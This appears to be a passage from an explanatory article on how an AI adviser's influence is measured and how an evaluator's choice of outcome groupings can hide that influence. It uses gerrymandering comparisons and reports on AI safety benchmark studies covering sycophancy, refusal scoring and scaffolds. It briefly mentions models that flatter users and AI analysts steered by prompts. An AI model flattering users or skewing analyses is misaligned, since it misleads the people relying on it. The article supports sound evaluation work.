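A difference within a cell doesn't necessarily mean the message changed anyone's mind about the thing that differs. Message 2 might persuade cautious firms, which always commission audits, to deploy rather than delay. The share of launches with an audit would then rise even though no firm had changed its view of audits. The adviser would still have influenced the outcomes, but the reviewer should describe the influence as a change in which firms deploy.

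This test can expose a broad label such as "resolved", a threshold that hardly anyone crosses, or an effect on how two variables are related. It can't reveal influence on something nobody recorded, or effects that appear after the records end. It also works only if the reviewer thinks of the right split.

### Searching for the largest difference

A computer can search for the right split. Total variation distance gives the largest possible difference between two messages without a search. Every event divides the outcomes into two cells, one where it happens and one where it doesn't, so this distance is the maximum over all two-cell partitions.

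The reviewer can construct that worst case by putting every outcome that is more likely after message 1 in one cell and the rest in the other. For the firm, this gives the partition "audited or not", whose distance is 0.6.

An unrestricted search finds differences nobody cares about. If the records include the minutes of the firm's meetings, the largest difference will probably be in which of the adviser's phrases the minutes quote. The distance could then be close to 1 even if the firm ignored the advice. In a small dataset, the search will also pick up differences due to chance.

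The reviewer and the evaluator therefore need to agree on a class of partitions before searching. For example, they might allow any two-cell partition that someone can define with one or two of the listed variables. With 20 yes/no variables, that gives:

- 20 partitions that use one variable;
- 760 that pick out one combination of two variables, such as "deployed without an audit", because there are 190 pairs with four combinations each;
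- 190 that record only whether two variables have the same answer, such as whether one party won both chambers of a parliament.

A computer can score all 970 almost instantly. Kearns and colleagues similarly restricted their search for unfairly treated groups to those that a limited set of rules can define.

Even a restricted search exaggerates influence, because the largest of 970 estimates is partly luck. If each variable behaves like a fair coin and each message has 500 trials, the largest difference would be roughly 9 or 10 points even for an adviser with no influence. The reviewer can remove this bias by using half the trials to find the worst partition and the other half to measure it, though the estimate will be less precise.

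This test can find an influence that the reviewer wouldn't have thought to look for, but only within the agreed class. The 970 partitions would miss an influence that shows up only in three variables together. The search also doesn't show whether the evaluator's choice was unusual. To judge that, the reviewer needs to compare the reported score with those from other reasonable partitions.

### Comparing it with other reasonable partitions

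A multiverse analysis tests whether a result depends on one set of choices by repeating the study's calculations with every reasonable combination of choices. A specification curve plots the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one.

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied this to an earlier study with 12 hypotheses. Only a few combinations of analysis choices gave results similar to the original. Analyses that used seven-day periods reproduced at most six of the 12 results, whatever the other choices were. An influence score could depend just as heavily on the follow-up period.

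Researchers who study electoral gerrymandering use a similar comparison, which has also appeared in expert testimony. *A Comparison of Metrics for the Identification of Partisan Gerrymandering* (2021) describes how a computer first draws at least 1,000 maps that would be legal, which usually means that their districts are contiguous and have roughly equal populations. The researchers then check whether the real map is an outlier among them.

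*Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin* (2017) compared the state's legislative map with 19,184 computer-drawn maps and found that it was more favourable to Republicans than over 99% of them. A comparison with 84,500 maps gave the same results.

To apply this to an adviser, the reviewer scores many reasonable partitions on the same data and finds where the published one ranks. The data must be detailed enough to regroup, as in the second test.

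#### The firm's seven partitions

There are seven ways to divide the firm's four outcomes into two cells:

| First cell (the second contains everything else) | Mutual information, in bits | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0 | 0 |
| Deployed with an audit, or delayed without one | 0 | 0 |
| Deployed without an audit | 0.091 | 0.3 |
| Deployed with an audit | 0.091 | 0.3 |
| Delayed without an audit | 0.091 | 0.3 |
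| Delayed with an audit | 0.091 | 0.3 |
| Audited | 0.278 | 0.6 |

The published partition, "deployed or not", ties for the lowest score. Five of the seven partitions show some influence, so the finding of no influence depends on the grouping.

This is very weak evidence that the evaluator meant to hide anything. Someone who picked one of the seven partitions at random would get a zero two times in seven (29%). The evaluator may also have chosen deployment because an investor asked about it. Even if only deployment had scored zero, the chance of picking it at random would have been one in seven, far higher than the one in a hundred of the Wisconsin study. Eight outcomes would give 127 two-cell partitions and ten would give 511, so the test is much more informative with more detailed records.

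An extreme rank wouldn't prove intent either. *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) cautions that an extreme outlier *may* indicate that someone drew a map with a goal beyond the legal criteria, and partisan advantage is only one such goal. An email or a draft showing that an evaluator saw the results and then changed the partition would be better evidence of intent.

An evaluator who knows about this test can choose a partition whose score is fairly low but not low enough to stand out, so a middling rank doesn't show that the partition was drawn fairly. Reviewers could measure how often that works by drawing partitions to hide a known influence and counting how many the test misses. *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025) did this for electoral maps. The test's ability to detect maps deliberately biased by computer was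 fairly stable across parties and election years.

#### What to compare

The ranking is easiest to interpret when the score measures something people understand. *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024) points out that an outlier in the number of districts a party wins has a clear meaning, which an outlier in a more abstract measure of fairness may lack. This favours probability points over bits for measuring an adviser's influence. If the reviewer uses bits, comparing partitions with the same number of cells is fairer, because finer partitions can score higher.

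The reviewer can also look for a typical partition without using any results. In *Implications of Distance over Redistricting Maps*, Esmaeili, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022) defined a distance between maps that does not depend on how people voted, and used it to find a "central" map. Known gerrymanders lay very far from it compared with other valid maps.

For an adviser, the reviewer could ask people to group outcomes by the differences they care about. The distance between two people's partitions could be the number of pairs of outcomes that one person puts together and the other separates. The central partition would be the one with the smallest total distance from everyone's. Nobody would need to know which message led to which outcome, so nobody could choose the partition for the score it produces. But a central partition mostly reflects the majority, so it could miss distinctions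 that matter to a small group with a lot at stake.

Researchers disagree about how to read the full set of results. *IPMAN* (2026) contrasts readings that focus on the estimates, such as the smallest and largest, with those that focus on the choices behind them. The second kind is usually more useful to a reviewer. In the firm's table, the score is zero only when each cell contains one outcome with an audit and one without, so the result depends on how the partition treats audits.

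*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) checks ten papers and marks the three choices that most often overturned each finding. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) suggests mapping where a conclusion stays the same and where it changes, rather than plotting a spread of estimates. Such a map suits a yes/no claim like "the adviser changes this outcome by less than 5 points".

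### How far scoring choices can move a safety result

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides evidence that such choices matter in AI safety. The study measured how models perform on safety benchmarks, not how they influence people, so its figures can't be applied to an adviser's score. But they show how much a result can depend on decisions many readers would never notice.

Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and appropriate refusal of requests. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by having a second copy criticise the first one's answer. This produced 60,112 scored evaluations.

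The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, while the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. Part of the 15.1% arises because some benchmarks are harder than others and each defines a safe answer differently. But an evaluator who picks the benchmark also picks its difficulty and its definition of a safe answer.

A separate experiment with 4,400 responses from five of the models compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions:

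| Share of safe or correct answers | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Gringras reports these differences, of about 5 to 20 points, as effects of format. A fifth test, on facts about AI, showed no clear difference. The format also changed which model looked best at avoiding sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 with multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 4.6 with open-ended ones. Because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, the differences combine the effects of format and scoring.

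Scoring rules also affected the results in the main study. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for key phrases, although the registered plan was to use a language model as the judge. Gringras later compared the two methods on five exploratory findings and found that the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them.

Gringras also drew specification curves. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety in all 18 versions of the main analysis, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. A broader curve had 384 versions, and map-reduce lowered measured safety in 249 of the 256 that included it. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one convenient choice of analysis.

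The scaffold with a critic gave less consistent results. The main analysis showed a small but statistically significant fall in safety of 0.8 points, whereas 74.2% of the versions in the broader curve showed a significant improvement. A reviewer could therefore get opposite impressions of this scaffold from two sets of analyses that the same researcher considered reasonable.

The registered plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 versions. Gringras lists the change in this number among the departures from the plan, along with a different main statistical model and an added sixth AI model. Readers can judge these changes by comparing them with the dated plan.

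### Who should draw, run and check the partition

The developer gains most from a low score, so it has a conflict of interest if it does all three jobs, even though having the adviser and the data would make that convenient. The people affected are better placed to choose the variables, through surveys like those used to develop core outcome sets. The developer or a hired evaluator can then run the trials, as long as someone independent of both has access to the raw outcomes.

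Published AI evaluations rarely get this kind of check. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 results on AI models and found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, 51.9% of the comparisons differed by more than 5%. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the evaluation.

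Conflicts of interest can also be indirect. Gringras built the testing software mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study. When that model's results were excluded, map-reduce caused a fall of 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. Gringras discloses the conflict and asks an independent team to repeat the work with software built with a different model.

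The trial guidelines describe four levels of openness. Researchers can disclose what they did, share their data and code, have an independent party verify both, and have others repeat the work. A reviewer needs at least the second level, shared data and code, to split cells or try other partitions.

An independent reviewer might use AI systems to run the many analyses that the fourth test requires, which greatly reduces the work. But *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that explicit or repeated encouragement could substantially steer what AI analysts concluded from the same data, even though many of their methods were defensible. It recommends publishing the exact prompts along with the code.

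A public registration lets everyone check the plan, but it also lets a developer train the adviser to score well on the listed variables. The reviewer could instead file a sealed registration, which is dated but stays private until testing ends.

#### Gerrymandering the set of reasonable partitions

Whoever decides which partitions count as reasonable can manipulate the comparison without changing the published partition. The firm's evaluator could add 20 versions of "deployed or not" with slightly different deadlines. If all 20 score zero, 22 of the 27 partitions score zero, and "deployed or not" looks typical. The evaluator could also leave out every partition that mentions audits, arguing that the study is about launch dates.

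The law gives electoral maps some protection against this by setting criteria for a valid map, although Esmaeili and colleagues note that the criteria still allow an enormous number of maps. No law defines a valid partition of an adviser's outcomes. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) likewise notes that no multiverse is the "correct" one. It warns that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a meaningful effect, and that researchers could use AI to generate many results and pick the ones they want.

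Reporting the largest score as well as the ranking is a partial answer. The 20 extra versions of deployment change the ranking, but the largest score is still 0.278 bits. Adding partitions can never lower the largest score, so an evaluator can reduce it only by leaving a partition out.

This suggests that any affected group should be allowed to add a partition to the set, and nobody should be allowed to remove one. A critic could abuse this rule by adding hundreds of partitions in the hope that one scores high by chance. To limit this, each group should have to submit its partitions before anyone sees results, with a sentence on who cares about the distinction and why. Someone still has to reject frivolous partitions, but a public list of rejections, with reasons, is much easier to argue about than a set that one evaluator chose in private.

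### A reporting template

The trial guidelines suggest stating the main claim in one sentence that names the population, the comparison, the effect size with its uncertainty, and the period. For the firm's adviser, with 500 firms per message, it could read: "Among firms that asked about a release, sending message 1 instead of message 2 changed the share that deployed within 90 days by 0 points (95% confidence interval −6 to 6) and the share that commissioned an audit by −60 points (−65 to −55)."

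The rest of the report can fit in a table. The 90 days and the counts are illustrative.

| Item | What to report | The firm's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | What the evaluator measured, who cares about it, and when the evaluator registered the list | Deployment (investors) and audits (customers), registered before the first trial |
| Cells | The exact boundaries, and any change since registration | Deployed or not; audited or not; no changes |
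| Baseline | What the evaluator compared each message with | Message 2; nobody measured what firms do without the adviser |
| Period | When the evaluator recorded each outcome | 90 days after the message |
| Raw outcomes | Counts for the finest cells on record, by message | Deployed without audit, deployed with, delayed without, delayed with: 200, 50, 200, 50 after message 1; 50, 200, 50, 200 after message 2 |
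| Within-cell influence | What each published partition leaves out, or "unknown" | 0.278 bits for "deployed or not"; 0 for "audited or not" |
| Range across partitions | The lowest and highest scores, who chose the set, and where the published partition ranks | 0 to 0.278 bits, or 0 to 60 points, over all seven two-cell partitions; "deployed or not" ties for lowest |
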